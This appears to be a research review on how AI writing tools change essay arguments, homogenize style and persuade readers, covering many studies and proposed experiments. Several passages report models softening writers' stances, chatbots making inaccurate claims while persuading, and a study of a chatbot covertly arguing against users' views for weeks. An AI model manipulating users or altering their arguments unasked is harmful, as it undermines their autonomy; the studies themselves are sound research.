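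The usual remedy is to compare everyone who had access to the model with everyone who did not, regardless of how much they used it. This keeps the benefit of random assignment but dilutes the effect. If the 28 light users were as neutral as the control group, a 68.9% increase among the 27 heavy users would shrink to about 34% across all 55, which an experiment with 100 people could easily miss.

If selection explained everything, light users would be neutral less often than the control group (18% compared with 30% in the library example), because undecided people would have become heavy users instead. Abdulhai and colleagues found that light users' essays lay among the control group's in a map of semantic embeddings, and that the two groups rated their essays similarly. This is mild evidence against strong selection, although neither finding is a measure of stance.

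Even so, it would be surprising if the model had no effect. In *Argument Collapse*, models writing alone took strong positions less often than people did, and someone who submits a model's text also submits the position it takes. The experiment is therefore decent evidence about the essays that heavy users turn in, but weaker evidence that the model caused the difference. It also used only one question, which limits how far the result generalizes, especially since that question so readily invites the answer "up to a point". And a neutral essay doesn't show that its writer's own view has become neutral.

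### Essays from before ChatGPT

The second design avoids the selection problem. In 2021, 86 university students each wrote a newspaper-style opinion essay for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft, and the student revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

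The study used five instructions. The general one was to revise the essay, and the grammar one was to revise it for grammar. The one labeled "minimal" was actually to rewrite the essay at a similar length. The last two were to finish the essay, as if the draft were only its first paragraph, and to expand on its ideas in more depth. Both call for new material, so it is unsurprising if they change the meaning a lot.

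On a map of the essays' embeddings, the students' revisions moved essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in roughly the same direction, into an area where no student's essay had been. This happened with all three models, and the researchers report a common direction even for grammar edits.

How much a model changes an essay depends heavily on the instruction. When the models did not see the expert's comments, grammar edits moved the essays by an average of 0.04 for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-5 mini, while "minimal" edits moved them by 0.35 and 0.24. The finding that even minimal edits change an essay a lot therefore applies to rewriting rather than to grammar correction.

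The experts' comments also affect how much the essays change. With a second embedding model, grammar edits moved the essays by about 0.01 without the comments and by 0.03 to 0.04 with them. The experts had commented on claims and evidence as well as wording, and a model told to fix the grammar but also given advice to add evidence may well do both. The grammar prompt also lacked an instruction to leave everything else alone, which a careful user might include.

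A model can also shift essays in the same direction without homogenizing them. If three essays score 2, 5 and 9 on some scale and a model's edits raise each score by 10, the new scores are 12, 15 and 19, which are as far apart as before. To show that editing makes essays more alike, researchers have to compare the distances between them before and after.

### What an edit can do to one argument

Individual essays show more clearly how the arguments changed. One student wrote that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to revise for grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that America was not ready, since "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The revision kept the main claim but gave a reason that supports the opposite conclusion. The essay's embedding would probably change little, because nearly all the same ideas remain.

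Another student wrote an essay firmly opposing self-driving cars because of hackers, computer errors and cost. The table shows what happened to the essay's conclusion in the student's own revision and in three of GPT-5 mini's revisions.

| Version | Verdict on self-driving cars | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | "more of a hindrance to society than a help" | Improve human-driven cars and educate drivers |
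| Student's revision | The same words | The same |
| Grammar edit | "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help in the near term" | The same, plus continued, well-regulated testing |
| "Minimal" edit | They "present serious trade-offs" | The same, "rather than rushing to replace the entire fleet" |
| General edit | Their risks "outweigh the advantages" | Slow down deployment, strengthen cybersecurity and expand accessible transport |

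Each of the model's versions still leans against self-driving cars. But the grammar edit limits the verdict to the near term and allows for further testing, and the "minimal" edit replaces the verdict with a discussion of pros and cons. The general edit is as firm as the student's own version, so a heavier edit does not always weaken the stance.

Students sometimes changed their arguments too. One student opened her draft with a story about a roommate's friends who crashed on the way to a birthday party, discussed both sides, and ended by saying she would not buy a self-driving car. In her revision, she argued directly against popularizing the cars, adding that they would put drivers out of work and make passengers less attentive. GPT-5 mini's general edit of the same draft instead supported "continued development and careful integration". Both revisions changed the main argument, but only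 the student's could be evidence of what she had come to think.

These essays illustrate kinds of change but don't show how common each kind is. To measure that, researchers would need people to compare the main argument and each reason before and after revision in all 86 essays. The students' revisions are also an imperfect standard, because students may change less for a study than they would for a grade or publication. That would make the models' changes look larger by comparison.

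### An experiment in which the content seemed to survive

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about meaning in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). Besides tracking online writing over time, they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT. They told the models, for example, to rephrase the text or to improve its syntax and grammar.

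The researchers scored each text's complexity by averaging five measures. Four concern vocabulary, such as how many words occur only once, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically related words. They then calculated the variance of the scores, which measures how much the texts differ in complexity. Overall, the paper reports that the variance fell by 21% to 50% after rewriting.

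The two instructions above, the three models and the two kinds of text make twelve combinations. Variance fell in eleven of them, by about 16% to 50%, though not all of these falls were statistically significant. Variance rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

To check whether the rewriting preserved meaning, Sourati and colleagues compared the embeddings of each text before and after. 87% of the similarities were above 0.95, where 1 means identical. Four of the researchers also rated the similarity of 20 pairs of Reddit stories, with an average score of 2.97 out of 3. The paper concludes that models make writing styles more alike while keeping the core content.

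### Why the two studies disagree

The two research groups disagree partly about what counts as a large change. Abdulhai and colleagues compare a model's edit with the author's own revision, while Sourati and colleagues ask whether a text is still close to the original. If we treat the shifts in the first study as one minus similarity, grammar edits of 0.04 to 0.05 correspond to similarities of about 0.95, which Sourati and colleagues would count as preserving the content. This conversion is rough because the studies used different embedding models, whose scales don't match. Still, the two groups could be describing much the same change in opposite ways.

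The difference in prompts doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because the prompts were fairly similar. "Rephrase the following text" mostly left similarities above 0.95, while asking for an essay to be rewritten at a similar length produced some of the largest shifts in the other study.

The kind of text probably matters more. A horror story has no position for a model to soften, and an abstract reports results that the authors have already settled. An essay about self-driving cars makes a claim that the model can hedge and gives reasons it can replace. However, Sourati and colleagues also found high similarity for speeches from the US Congress, many of which argue for something, so the kind of text can't be the whole explanation either.

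The speeches also suggest that similarity scores can miss politically relevant changes. Sourati and colleagues trained software to predict a speaker's party from the original speeches, then applied it to the rewritten ones, where it labeled Republicans as Democrats more often. The models that rewrote the speeches may only have replaced words that Republicans tend to use, or they may have changed what the speakers argued, and embedding similarity could be high in either case.

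The models also differed. GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries are now old, while GPT-5 mini, the newest model Abdulhai and colleagues used, made the largest changes in their general revisions. Newer models may make larger edits. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same essays to old and new models with both sets of prompts, then having people check the arguments. Until then, the safest reading is that polishing reliably narrows style and can also change an argument in ways that average similarity scores do not capture.

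### Editing a model's draft

Many people work in the opposite order, letting a model write first and then making the text their own. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works for writing style in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*. They analyzed writing by 81 people, who each chose six personal writing tasks, such as wedding vows or an apology. Participants completed some tasks alone. For the others, they listed details to include, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft of about 150 words for them to edit. The researchers randomly divided each person's tasks between the two conditions, so heavy AI users could not opt into one of them.

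The study then measured how similar the texts were, using a style embedding trained to place texts by the same author close together. Editing moved the drafts away from the model's style and toward the participant's unaided style, but they were still much closer to the model's, by 1.43 standard deviations. The edited drafts also resembled other participants' edited drafts more than they resembled the participant's own unaided texts.

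The writers did not notice this. They said their edited drafts represented their style as well as what they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit a model's draft in future. They had removed dashes, replaced "assistance" with "help" and, in about 31% of drafts, corrected facts. These may be the changes that matter to them, in which case the embedding measures features of style that they don't care about. It may also have underestimated how well they restored their own style, because it compared a person's vows with, say, their apologies instead of with other vows they had written.

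The experiment is another reason to check the drafts instead of relying on writers' own accounts of what a model changed, although it did not measure arguments and the participants had supplied the content themselves.

### Effects across many experiments

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with suggestions from GPT-3, or with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences. Essays became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. Most of the added similarity came from the text InstructGPT contributed, while the text people wrote themselves was as varied as in essays written without a model. The addition of model text seems to explain the convergence better than a change in how the writers argued.

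Most later experiments had similar results. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effects from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI and people working alone. According to the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), AI use increased similarity by an average of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would be higher than a randomly chosen score from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

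That effect is small, and much smaller than the gap between what models and people write separately. People who use a model evidently still contribute a good deal of variety. De Rooij and Biskjaer point out that small effects can add up when so many people use similar systems.

The average also covers four very different kinds of task. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, lists open-ended exercises (such as finding uses for a paperclip), generating ideas for a specific problem, writing, and visual art. The effect was strongest for specific problems, such as how to improve public transport, and did not clearly differ among the other three. Arguing about a policy resembles working on a specific problem, since the writer has to find a few reasons that bear on one question. Argumentative writing may therefore converge more than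 the average suggests, but the analysis did not test this directly.

### Which ways of using a model keep the writer's argument

People can have a model write the whole draft, accept its suggestions as they go, ask only for feedback, or write their own draft before using it. The best comparison would randomly assign writers to these four modes, record each writer's initial position and reasons, and check how many remain in the finished text. Each study here covers part of this comparison.

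Having the model write the whole draft is the riskiest way to use it. The heavy users' essays differed most from unaided writing, and editing the draft afterward left most of the model's style in place. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) reports that students who often had ChatGPT write entire essays felt the least ownership of them. A writer who has a clear position can tell the model to defend it, but in *Argument Collapse* this kind of guidance did not bring the models' reasons closer to the reasons people gave.

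Personalizing the model's text does not necessarily help. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), participants whose writing tool drew on passages they had highlighted while reading made an average of 588 edits, compared with 1,847 among people using the ordinary tool, and felt less ownership of the result. Writers may have less reason to change text that already seems to reflect their interests.

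Using a model only for feedback looks safer, but there is little evidence for this. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, randomly assigned 24 students to write without a model, with unlimited access, or with at most three short replies offering general guidance. The essays in the unlimited group were more similar to the model's output. Five of the eight students with limited access would have submitted their essay as independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten.

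The limited group also got replies that were fewer, shorter and of a different kind, so we can't tell which limit helped. Even short guidance can supply a reason. One student in this group, writing about whether to study what interests you, mentioned that income matters for happiness up to "around $75,000". The figure probably came from the chatbot, a Gemini model, although the two heavy users who cited it had used an OpenAI model.

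A model asked for feedback can also end up writing part of the essay. One light user in the money experiment asked how to make a draft clearer, received a rewritten opening and used it word for word. Another light user submitted a finished essay, received praise and some additional points, and changed nothing.

Writers who draft an argument before using a model settle their position before the model can influence it, and they have a record to compare with the final version. This does not protect the argument if they then accept a complete rewrite, as the essays on self-driving cars show, so the result also depends on how carefully they check each change.

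Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, studied that step in a data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, four of them deliberately flawed. One recommended a theory with made-up references, another recommended an irrelevant data source, and a third misinterpreted possible results. Accepting any of these three would damage the support for the proposal, not just its wording. The fourth placed the hypothesis after a long introduction, where it was hard to find.

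Students who only had to choose which suggestions to accept accepted 65% of the flawed ones. Those who also had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41%, and still accepted sound suggestions about as often (86% compared with 81%). This is good evidence that a small obstacle makes people more selective, though many of the justifications were superficial. The course set no rules about using AI while drafting, so some drafts may not have been entirely the students' own.

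Developers could also make changes easier to check. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) observe that models asked to make an argument more appropriate for a discussion often make changes throughout the text and alter its meaning, whereas people tend to make self-contained edits that preserve it. They trained a model to suggest changes one sentence at a time, so that a writer can accept or reject each separately. After several rounds of editing, the arguments were almost as appropriate as after a full rewrite. But writers still have to recognize bad suggestions. Students in Tao and colleagues' experiment could also judge each suggestion separately, and they accepted most of the flawed ones unless they had to explain their decisions.

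## Testing whether model arguments change readers' beliefs and reasoning

Writers who reject all of a model's suggestions have still read them, and many people ask chatbots about politics without writing anything of their own. Researchers have run many experiments on whether reading a model's arguments changes people's minds. These experiments measure beliefs well, but few measure reasoning.

### How a persuasion experiment works

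Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win support for opening the town library on Sundays. They ask 400 residents to rate their support from 0 to 100, then randomly assign half to a chat in which the model argues for Sunday opening and half to a chat about cats and dogs. Afterward, everyone rates their support again. If average support rises from 40 to 52 in the first group and from 40 to 43 in the second, the effect of the argument is 12 − 3 = 9 points. A follow-up survey some weeks later shows how much of that effect has lasted.

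Researchers include the chat about pets because ratings can change without any argument. This matters most when they recruit only people with strong views. Some of these people will have given a higher rating than they usually would, so their next rating tends to be lower whatever they read in between.

A nine-point effect reveals little about how readers reason. Three residents' support could rise from 40 to 60 for different reasons after the model tells them that the library's computers are full by noon. Ann always believed that a town should pay for services people use, but didn't know that this one was busy. Ben skimmed the evidence and assumed the model was right. Only Carl argues in a new way. He had never thought of heavy use as a reason to spend public money, and the next month he uses it to argue for longer hours at the swimming pool.

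### Autocomplete and opinion

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes the social media experiment that Sourati and colleagues cite as evidence of influence. The 1,506 participants each wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had prompted to argue either for or against social media. In a survey afterward, 45% of the people who had seen favorable suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Critical suggestions moved opinion about as far the other way.

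The researchers did not ask for opinions beforehand, because stating an opinion might have committed people to it. They asked afterward what participants had thought before the task, but found that the suggestions had influenced these answers too, which makes recalled opinions a poor substitute for ratings taken in advance.

Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published two more experiments in *Science Advances* in 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, designed to favor testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group had no autocomplete but read the model's arguments as a list before writing.

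Without the list, any change of opinion could have come from learning new arguments for testing. People who read the list learned the arguments too, but autocomplete users shifted further, so the cause must be how they encountered the arguments. Autocomplete users ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than the control group on a five-point scale. The comparison shows that autocomplete persuades more than a list, but it doesn't show that the act of writing is the reason, because suggestions also arrive one at a time and respond to what the person has just typed, and people may read them more carefully.

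About 30% of the autocomplete users accepted no suggested words, and their opinions were also closer to the model's. These people selected themselves, as the heavy users in the money experiment did, but here the selection probably makes the effect look smaller. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started further from its position.

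In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who saw biased suggestions from GPT-4 moved toward the model's position, and the control group did not move. Warning people about the bias, either before they wrote or immediately afterward, did not reduce the shift. An experiment of this size could miss a small benefit from the warnings, but it should have detected a large one. Most people never noticed the bias, and roughly three-quarters of those who saw suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

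The survey recorded participants' positions but not their reasons, although the model could suggest both. When a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", the model continued that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Someone who moved from 3 to 4 on the scale may have started to see the death penalty as a constitutional question, or may have become a little more opposed to it for reasons they already had.

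Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to find the mechanism, and she named three possibilities. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have just written, they may infer their opinion from it, or the model's arguments may come to mind more easily when they answer the survey. Only the third would change which reasons people readily think of, and that effect might wear off within the hour.

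There is some evidence that suggestions affect which ideas people have, at least while they are writing. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, analyzed 1,291 writing sessions on the social media question. The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were about four times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it. Part of this increase came from text people had accepted from the model, but when the researchers counted only the words people had written themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Some of this association may run the other way, because the model continues what the person has already typed, so someone who has just mentioned loneliness is more likely to get a suggestion about it.

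### What makes a chatbot's argument persuasive

Chatbots can argue at much greater length than autocomplete, and researchers have tested them on a much larger scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom took part in experiments with 19 models on 707 political issues, with conversations averaging nine minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

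The researchers also counted checkable factual claims. Strategies that produced more of these claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim, but they could also make the model less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o argued from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies.

This does not prove that the claims themselves persuade people, because a model told to use facts may also sound more confident or keep closer to the question. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to a direct test. They compared models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, and the models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. They then made a model write at a debater's length and pace, about 55 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words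 at once. The model made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The slower pace probably affected more than the number of claims, since participants also felt less well understood, but their ratings of the model's arguments fell considerably more than their ratings of how well it understood them.

Nobody knows yet why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. People were not checking the claims very well. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect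 it.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested what made GPT-4's arguments persuasive by removing one feature at a time. Each of the 1,290 American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 then argued against it. The table shows how far belief fell, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
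|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts or reasoning was clearly weaker. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so telling people about the model's aim, for example, might still reduce the effect by a point or two. The version without facts also told more stories and said more about how conspiracy theories hurt people, so this result compares evidence with other ways of persuading. In a second experiment, the standard conversation, now with GPT-5.2, reduced belief by 14.6 points, while an unrelated chat reduced it by 1.4.

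The short replies help test whether the number of claims matters. They contained about 18 factual claims per conversation, compared with 26 in the full-length replies. At 0.3 points per claim, this should have made the model about 2.5 points less persuasive, but belief fell slightly further. Perhaps later claims add less than earlier ones, or perhaps relevance matters more than quantity, since the participants had told the model exactly why they believed the theory.

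If most of the effect came from counterevidence, as Costello and colleagues conclude, their participants changed their minds in an ordinary way, by learning facts that counted against a belief and becoming less confident in it, as Ann did when she learned about the busy computers. People's beliefs can change like this without any change in how they reason.

### How long the effects last and how often they occur

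Much of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In their 2026 experiments, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

These experiments also guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that guarantee. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. That group's opinions moved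 by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, people in another group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

The covert arguments were rare. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in that group never saw it do so. Even among people who received at least one argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention in a conversation about something else seems to persuade people far less than a sustained argument.

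This is reassuring about secret political campaigns, but less so about help with essays. A student who asks for help with an essay on basic income has started the kind of focused conversation that was rare in the field experiment. But the model usually isn't instructed to persuade the student, so the large effects of open persuasion may not apply either.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to act, for example by signing a petition. Information helped change opinions but not behavior. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that a change in someone's rating will show up in the arguments they make later.

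### Weighing a model's reasons or deferring to it

Political experiments rarely show whether people weigh a model's reasons, like Ann, or accept its conclusion without weighing them, like Ben, though experiments on advice and puzzles come closer to showing this.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), a model recommended what to do in everyday moral dilemmas and gave good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice without reasons, and absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive. People seem to have checked the advice for obvious nonsense but otherwise decided whether to accept it without relying on the reasons.

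This looks like the opposite of the result for conspiracy theories, where a model lost most of its effect when it argued without facts. The results may differ because someone who believes the moon landings were staged is missing evidence that a model can supply, while someone wondering whether to tell a friend an awkward truth probably knows the considerations already and wants help deciding between them.

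Even so, a model's reasons can sway people on subjects they know well. Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2026), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible the answers to common-sense questions were. On average, ratings rose when people saw a model's case for an answer and fell when they saw its case against one. The study measured how people judged an answer with an argument in front of them, so it is not evidence of how they would approach the next question.

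Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a model's judgment as one's own with little scrutiny. They gave people seven logic puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer, as Dolan (2026) reported in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

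Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to give right answers on some puzzles and wrong answers on others. People without access to it solved about 46% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time.

This is good evidence that people skip reasoning they could have done themselves, though doing so isn't always foolish. On these figures, access to the chatbot would raise the average score unless it was wrong on more than about six puzzles in ten. People surrendered less when they had a reason to be careful. In another experiment, a 20-cent bonus combined with immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Surrender differs from learning to reason as the model does, because someone who copies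 "five cents" from a chatbot doesn't learn a new method.

People can learn to distrust a model, at least when they can see that it is wrong. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that the share of people who went along with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after they recognized that it was arguing for a wrong answer in a quiz. By contrast, Landes and colleagues found that a model's past performance did not affect how persuasive its moral advice was, perhaps because it is much harder to be sure that moral advice is wrong.

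### Judging arguments and making them

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning more directly in *Label Over Logic?* by asking 505 people to rate how logical 32 news comments were. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as treating a tradition as proof that a practice is right. The researchers varied only what they told people about who had written the comments.

On a five-point scale, the fallacious comments scored an average of 3.35 when people believed a human had written them, 2.53 when they believed AI had, and 2.40 without a label. The labels made little difference to the ratings of sound comments. People seem to become more lenient toward bad reasoning when told that a person wrote it, rather than stricter when told that AI did. Researchers could collect the same ratings before and after several weeks of chatbot use to see whether people get better or worse at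 spotting fallacies.

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports on Talk2AI, a project in which 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with the same model about climate change, health misinformation or math anxiety, 3,080 conversations in all. After each one, participants rated the strength of their original arguments, and these ratings stayed largely stable.

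Participants' convictions stayed stable, which suggests that repeated conversations did not weaken them. But every participant talked to a model, so there was no control group to show how the ratings would have changed without these conversations. The software also offered participants sentence openings for challenging the model, such as "What you wrote is incorrect because", which may have helped them keep their views.

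Carrillo and colleagues also report that people and models each used a fallacy in about one turn in six. They detected fallacies by running an automatic classifier on text that a model had translated from Italian into English. The figure is rough because they chose the classifier's cutoffs themselves, and stricter cutoffs would give a lower rate. The similar rates also don't show that people picked up fallacies from the models, since people argued fallaciously long before chatbots existed.

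### The missing measurement

None of these experiments asked people afterward to argue the case in their own words and then checked whether they reused the model's reasons, and published studies that do so are hard to find. Bhat and colleagues looked at the topics in people's own sentences, but only while the model was still making suggestions. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) counts the distinct arguments people made in group discussions, and reports that a bot labeled as an AI moderator increased the number by about 8%. This is a counterexample to the idea that models always narrow debate, but the count goes up whether people repeat the bot's arguments or think of new ones.

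The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Most importantly, the model would defend the same position with different reasons in different chats. Residents would first rate their support for Sunday opening and write a short letter about it. The researchers would then randomly assign each resident to one of three chats. In the first, the model would argue for Sunday opening because people need the computers to apply for jobs. In the second, it would argue that people need somewhere warm in winter. The third chat would be about something unrelated. Two weeks later, everyone would write a new letter without help, and raters who don't know which chat each person had would list the reasons in both letters.

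Suppose 30% of the people who heard about job-seekers now give that reason, compared with 12% of those who heard about winter. The 18-point difference is the effect of hearing the reason, because 12% would have given it anyway. With about 80 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. If the shares were 18% and 12%, it would need about 550 people in each group for the same chance of detecting the difference.

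The ratings would measure changes in support separately from changes in reasoning. If support rises by nine points after either chat but nobody reuses the model's reasons, people have accepted its conclusion without its argument. The model could also change how people argue without changing what they believe, for example if support stays the same but opponents' letters now begin by conceding that job-seekers need the computers.

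Researchers could use two more tasks to identify the warrant, the principle behind the reason. They could ask whether the writer would still want Sunday opening if the computers stood empty, and they could ask for a letter about the swimming pool. A writer who learned from the model that heavy use justifies public spending can apply that principle to the pool, as Carl did, but one who learned only that the computers are busy can't use that fact there.

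The dataset that *Talk2AI* (2026) describes could provide a cheaper first look. Participants wrote at least 50 words about their position at the start of each conversation and at least 50 more about their thoughts at the end. Researchers could check whether reasons that appear only in the later texts came from the model. The comparison group could be people who discussed the same topic with a model that never mentioned a given reason. This comparison would be imperfect, because what a model says depends partly on what the person has told it. Participants also wrote the later texts straight after the chat, so these texts could show that people had picked up a reason but not that they would still use it a month later.

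## Testing whether people keep the habits without the model

Suppose a student writes with a chatbot all term and then takes a handwritten exam. Her exam essay opens by conceding the other side's best point, as the chatbot's drafts did. She may have picked up the habit from the chatbot, but she may already have written that way, or her teacher may have taught the whole class to do it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how she wrote before the term and how comparable students without a chatbot write after it.

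### Why the last question has to be new

In the basic experiment, everyone first writes without a model to set a baseline. For the next few weeks, a randomly chosen half write with a model while the others, the control group, do the same exercises alone. The control group needs the exercises too because people change with practice. Everyone then writes unaided on new questions, and raters score the essays without knowing which group each writer was in. To measure the carry-over, researchers subtract the control group's change from the model group's.

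If the exercises and the final question are both about opening the library on Sundays, a writer who mentions job-seekers may just be remembering what the model wrote. That argument doesn't help with a final question about parking charges, so anything that still carries over must be more general, such as conceding a point first, hedging the claim or ending with a proposal for a trial period. A question about the swimming pool falls in between, because a writer can apply a learned principle to it but not a fact about the library.

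Researchers also have to wait days or weeks to test whether people have formed a habit, because someone tested a few minutes after a chat may just be repeating whatever is fresh in their mind.

### Ideas after the model is gone

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a version of this experiment with 61 university students and creative tasks. Each day, the students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and then as long as they liked to improve a product, for example by inventing new functions for virtual-reality glasses. Everyone worked alone on days 1 and 7. On the five days in between, 31 students used ChatGPT and the other 30 continued alone. A month later, they all listed uses for a sponge, again without help.

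The table shows the results for the everyday objects. Novelty is the sum of raters' scores for a student's ideas, and similarity comes from semantic embeddings.

| Day | Novelty, control group | Novelty, ChatGPT group | Similarity, control group | Similarity, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, everyone alone | 7.5 | 8.8 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 6, one group with ChatGPT | 14.8 | 39.8 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
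| 7, everyone alone | 13.0 | 17.6 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| A month later, everyone alone | 2.4 (apparently per idea) | 2.6 (apparently per idea) | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Most of the creative advantage disappeared as soon as the students lost ChatGPT. The remaining gap in novelty on day 7 was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). The paper's text reports no difference in creativity at the follow-up, but its table of tests shows significantly higher novelty for the former ChatGPT users. Both can be true if the former users listed more ideas of about the same average novelty, and they did cover more kinds of use (5.4 compared with 4.3).

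More surprisingly, the former users' ideas were still more alike than the control group's a month later. But the gap in similarity grew from 0.03 the day after they stopped using ChatGPT to 0.06 at the follow-up, and it would have shrunk if a habit were fading. The difference may come from the object used in the task, since the control group's similarity varied between 0.30 and 0.48 over the week. Students may also have used ChatGPT during the month, and five days of practice may have made the former users more likely to do so.

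Researchers can also easily overstate the statistical significance of a difference in similarity between groups. A group of 31 people contains 465 pairs, but these are not independent, because one person with very typical ideas affects 30 of them. A sound test would repeatedly shuffle people between the groups and check how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones.

An experiment with about 30 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.7 standard deviations. If an experiment this small finds a significant difference, it probably overestimates the size of that difference. The tasks also differ from argument. Listing uses for a sponge is a little like listing reasons, but participants don't have to defend the uses or decide which one matters most. The experiment is therefore a good reason to test carry-over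 in argument, but it is weak evidence of what that test would find.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) used larger groups and compared two kinds of help. In one experiment, 460 people listed creative uses for three objects. Some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, some saw seven general strategies for finding ideas, and the rest worked alone. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, everyone listed uses for a new object without help.

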